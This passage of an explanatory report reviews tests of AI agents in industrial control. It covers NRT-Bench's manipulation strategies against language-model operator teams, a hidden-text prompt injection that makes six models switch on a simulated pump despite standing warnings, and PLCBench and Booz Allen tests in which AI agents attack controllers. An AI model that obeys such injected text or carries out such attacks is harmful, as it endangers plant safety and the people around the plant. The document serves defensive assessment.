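- An impostor claims to be from the plant's own management or maintenance staff.
- A compromised supplier sends advisories or draft revisions of procedures.
- A compromised auxiliary agent gives false information to operators who consult it.

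The attacker can send up to ten messages per session. After each one, it receives a short excerpt of the operators' reaction, the number of active alarms, and notice of whether a filter blocked the message. The attacking model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, used this feedback to write the next message. Its four strategies were posing as an authority, building up to a harmful request over several messages, creating time pressure, and trying to extract or exploit the operators' hidden instructions.

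The simulator tracks six critical safety functions, including controlling the nuclear reaction, removing heat from the core and containing radioactive material. Each function is intact, degraded or lost, and an attack counts as successful only if at least one is lost. This measure doesn't require another AI model to rate the operators' answers, and it doesn't count messages that sound alarming but change nothing in the plant.

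Lee and colleagues first ran fresh attacks against two models under eight conditions, with 574 valid sessions for each model. Half of the conditions began with normal operation and half with the start of a coolant leak. GPT-5.4-mini's team lost a safety function in 23.7% of sessions and Claude Haiku 4.5's in 37.5%.

Refusing the requested action didn't always prevent harm. In some sessions, the attacker wanted the team to silence an alarm that the code never allows anyone to silence. GPT-5.4-mini's team still lost a safety function in 17.2% of these sessions, and Claude Haiku 4.5's in 42.2%. The messages may have led the operators to do something else harmful, or to neglect something necessary. Some teams might also have lost the function without an attack, especially during a leak. The results don't include a loss rate for runs without an attacker, which is needed to tell how much of the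 harm the messages caused.

### Replaying the same attacks against four models

In the fresh attacks, the two models received different messages. The attacking model's output is partly random, so a tested model can do badly in a session because the attacker happened to write a persuasive message. Lee and colleagues therefore replayed the messages from 149 recorded sessions to four models, in the same order and under the same conditions. If one model fails in a session and another doesn't, the difference can't be due to a better-written attack.

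The table shows how often each team lost a safety function.

| Strategy | GPT-5.4-mini, fresh attacks | Claude Haiku 4.5, fresh attacks | GPT-5.4-mini, replay | Claude Haiku 4.5, replay | Gemma 4 26B, replay | Qwen3.5 35B, replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 23.7% | 37.5% | 11.4% | 8.7% | 12.1% | 11.4% |
| Posing as an authority | 37.8% | 54.2% | 22.6% | 16.1% | 12.9% | 6.5% |
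| Gradual escalation | 29.2% | 50.3% | 4.9% | 12.2% | 7.3% | 12.2% |
| Time pressure | 18.9% | 34.5% | 8.3% | 4.2% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Hidden instructions | 9.0% | 10.6% | 13.8% | 3.4% | 10.3% | 6.9% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 did much worse than GPT-5.4-mini under fresh attacks but slightly better in the replay, where it lost 13 sessions and GPT-5.4-mini lost 17. The replay difference is small enough that it could easily be chance. The rates for single strategies are even less certain, since each comes from only 29 to 48 sessions.

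Claude Haiku 4.5 is probably easier to manipulate when the attacker can respond to its answers, as in the fresh attacks. In a replay, the attacker's later messages still respond to what another model said. Luck is a less likely explanation for the fresh attacks' results, because good and bad luck should mostly cancel out over 574 sessions.

Replay rates therefore probably understate the danger from an attacker who adapts. They may be lower still because Lee and colleagues kept only sessions with at least three messages. Most successful attacks needed three or fewer, so this rule may have excluded some of the quickest successes.

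Of the 149 sessions, 50 defeated at least one model and none defeated all four. Lee and colleagues conclude that the models have almost entirely different weaknesses. But chance alone would produce a similar pattern. If the models failed independently at their measured rates, the share of sessions that defeated at least one would be

1 − (1 − 0.114) × (1 − 0.087) × (1 − 0.121) × (1 − 0.114) ≈ 0.37

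That is about 55 sessions, close to the 50 observed, and the expected number defeating all four would be almost zero. Each model ran once on each recorded session, with one random seed. Repeating the sessions would show whether a model fails in the same ones each time, which would indicate a lasting weakness, or in different ones.

Lee and colleagues also suggest a panel of different models that allows an action only if every model agrees. In these sessions, the panel would have prevented every loss. They describe this result as an upper bound, because a real attacker could write messages aimed at the whole panel. A panel could also block actions the plant needs, and blocking or delaying a response during a coolant leak can itself cause harm.

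### Safeguards that depend on the model

Lee and colleagues tested ten optional filters, including one that requires operators to cite a procedure and one that checks where a message came from. With all ten on, GPT-5.4-mini's loss rate under fresh attacks fell from 27.1% to 20.2%, while Claude Haiku 4.5's rose from 36.4% to 38.5%. The rise is small enough to be chance, but the filters clearly didn't help Claude Haiku 4.5 much. The researchers suspect that it more often wrote its decisions as ordinary prose, which filters designed for structured requests couldn't classify.

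The safety advisor's effects varied even more. The table gives the loss rates for GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 without and with the advisor. Each rate is based on about 72 sessions.

| Condition | GPT-5.4-mini, without → with advisor | Claude Haiku 4.5, without → with advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation, no filters | 26.4% → 18.1% | 38.2% → 33.3% |
| Normal operation, all filters | 20.8% → 1.4% | 33.3% → 43.1% |
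| Coolant leak, no filters | 23.6% → 40.3% | 40.8% → 33.3% |
| Coolant leak, all filters | 29.2% → 29.2% | 44.4% → 33.3% |

In the logs, the Claude-based advisor approved many requests from false authorities that the GPT-based advisor rejected. However, the loss rate during a leak without filters was much higher with the GPT-based advisor. Each condition was run with only one seed, so the largest differences may not replicate. Even so, a vendor's claim that a safety advisor reduces attacks by some percentage means little unless the vendor names the model and the conditions.

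The water works could add recorded attacks to the tests it reruns after each change. It would also need some fresh attacks each time, because a new model might resist the old messages but still fail against an attacker who adapts. NRT-Bench used four fairly small models, so the water works can't use its rates to predict how a larger model would do.

### Two smaller experiments

Researchers from University West in Sweden and two other universities attacked the sensor data of a simulated factory in the 2025 study *Investigation of Cybersecurity Bottlenecks of AI Agents in Industrial Automation*. Their agents monitored temperature, pressure, vibration and humidity. The researchers built the system in two agent frameworks, CrewAI and LangFlow, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini in both. They simulated four attacks: flooding the system with traffic, injecting false readings, resending old readings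 as new ones, and feeding the AI inputs designed to mislead it.

The detector came from a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one neural network produces imitation data and another learns to tell it from real data. The researchers trained the second network on normal readings so that it would flag unusual ones, and passed anomalies to GPT-4o mini with an instruction to assess the situation and act automatically. They measured the share of attacks the system detected, its false alarms and related metrics.

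Such scores measure how well a detector recognises unusual data, not how often an attacker could make the agent do something harmful. The false data included temperature spikes, pressure drops and odd vibration patterns, which are easier to notice than a slow change. An old reading sent again is harder to catch because it was normal when recorded. To catch one, a detector needs to check its timestamp or compare it with readings from other sensors.

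The test also gave the defender a clean baseline. In the CrewAI version, one agent supplied normal data, another supplied attack data, and the detector compared the two. Operators of a plant under attack may not know which of their data are clean. The comparison between frameworks is also weak, because LangFlow's interface was too limited and the researchers moved that version to their own Python simulation.

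In a smaller, more informal experiment in November 2025, the blogger veganmosfet used hidden text on a web page to get six models to switch on a simulated pump. The agent's standing prompt included an instruction to prefer read-only actions unless asked, and the description of the tool for changing values included a warning that it controlled real industrial equipment. Neither stopped any of the models. The same hidden text worked on four open models of very different sizes, while GPT-4o and GPT-5 each needed different text.

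The "pump" was only a stored value with no water, pressure or safety logic behind it, so the experiment doesn't show what would have happened physically. Veganmosfet recommends removing every tool that can write to the SCADA system and also disabling such writes in the SCADA software. This would have stopped all six attacks, however the models interpreted the text.

### What an agent with controller access could do

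Other tests use AI agents as attackers and measure what they can do to industrial equipment. They bear on the consequences of hijacking a plant's agent, and say nothing about how likely a hijacking is. For one attack attempt,

P(physical harm) = P(hijacking) × P(physical harm, given a hijacking)

Attacker tests inform only the second factor, and only roughly, because an attacker's agent starts from a different position than a hijacked one.

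In *PLCBench*, agents attacked four commercial PLCs, each connected to a simulated process such as a heater or a set of water tanks. An agent began with a network connection to the PLC and an order to cause a particular hazard. It wasn't told how to communicate with the PLC or which stored values affected the process. An attack succeeded only if the hazardous condition lasted 30 seconds without a break, according to records the agent couldn't see.

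| Outcome | Runs, out of 240 |
|---|---|
| Read valid data from the controller | 142 |
| Changed a value that affects the process | 137 |
| Kept the process disturbed for 5 seconds | 115 |
| Kept the hazardous condition going for 30 seconds | 75 |

GPT-5.5 succeeded in 38 of its 48 runs, accounting for half of all successes. Gemini 3.5 Flash succeeded in 15 of its 48, Kimi K2.7 in 9, Sonnet 5 in 8 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 5. GPT-5.5 caused the hazard at least once with each of the 16 combinations of PLC and process, but succeeded in all three attempts with only 9 of them.

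Nearly a hundred runs failed because the agent never obtained valid data from the controller. A plant's own agent may already have a working connection, so the figure that matters most for a hijacking is the success rate among runs that had changed a relevant value, which was 55% (75 of 137). In a separate comparison on two of the PLCs, more detailed process information, which a monitoring agent would normally have, raised this rate from 44% to 64%.

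However, the agents in these tests had the harmful goal from the start and up to 100 actions to reach it. An attacker who has hidden an instruction in a work order must keep the plant's agent on the harmful task, possibly while an operator is watching. An agent without write access would fail the first time it tried to change the process, even if the attacker controlled it completely.

The results also illustrate how values within permitted limits can cause harm, as the usual chlorine dose can after a storm. In the heating process, the hazard began above 130°C, but the PLC forced cooling only above 135°C. In 20 of the 36 runs that changed a relevant value, the temperature stayed above 130°C for 30 seconds.

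Booz Allen ran a larger laboratory test, in which models achieved all eight objectives. According to Help Net Security, one run went from breaching the outer network to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. In another test, a model took control of a robotic arm and moved it. The operators had given the models only the network boundaries and no engineering documents.

InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026), a Greek press report, adds that Booz Allen published the findings on 6 October as preliminary and didn't name the two models it had used. A person approved each exploit and each physical action. Some defences worked for a time. One controller initially rejected a stop command, and a local setting prevented a remote motor start in one run. In other cases the models looked for another method or route.

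An objective can take several attempts, so meeting eight objectives doesn't imply a 100% success rate. Booz Allen also has a commercial interest in the results. Its *Cyber-Physical Defense Operations* presents the laboratory alongside the security services the company sells.

### What the simulators leave out

No two of these set-ups simplify a plant in the same way.

| Test | Safety systems | Operators | Timing | Equipment |
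|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRT-Bench | Simulated in text, with some actions always refused | Language models and a rule-based approver | Simulated steps, up to ten messages | One abstract plant |
| University West study | Alarm thresholds | None | Simulated sensor readings | Four kinds of sensor |
| Veganmosfet's SCADA experiment | None | None | No process that changes over time | A few stored values |
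| *PLCBench* | Protection inside the PLC's own program | None | Real controllers, runs of up to an hour | Four PLCs, attacked one at a time |
| Booz Allen's tests | Some real protective devices | People who approved the attacks | Real devices | Hundreds of devices from several makers |

Attacks tend to have worse results in simulations that lack safety systems than they would in a real plant. Real reactors have independent systems that can stop the reaction or start emergency cooling automatically. *PLCBench* put the protection in the same controller program that the agent was trying to influence, and didn't test independent safety equipment. A separate high-temperature switch could have ended some of the successful attacks.

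The effect of real operators is harder to predict. An operator who receives a strange order from the plant manager can phone the manager to check, but the simulated team in NRT-Bench can communicate only through a message system, so the benchmark may overstate how often false claims of authority succeed. It may also understate the success of other attacks, because its rule-based approver doesn't get tired and can't be talked into an exception, as a person can.

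The timing of a test can also overstate or understate the danger. A hazard that lasts 30 seconds in a simulated tank may end before it would damage real equipment, but in a faster process 30 seconds may be long enough to cause damage. Runs of an hour or less can't show harm that develops over weeks, such as harm from slightly high chlorine doses. NRT-Bench doesn't count a degraded safety function as a successful attack, although a real plant would have to treat it as a serious event.

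In *PLCBench*, agents read valid data in all 60 runs on one controller but in only 12 of 60 on another. Each of the four controllers had its own communication method and software, so the researchers couldn't tell which difference was responsible. A utility with another type of controller can't infer its risk from the average of these four. Booz Allen's laboratory had a far wider variety of equipment, but according to Help Net Security, the models mostly used default passwords and the devices' normal communication methods. A plant that has changed its passwords and restricted who can connect would be harder to attack, though the tests don't show how much harder.
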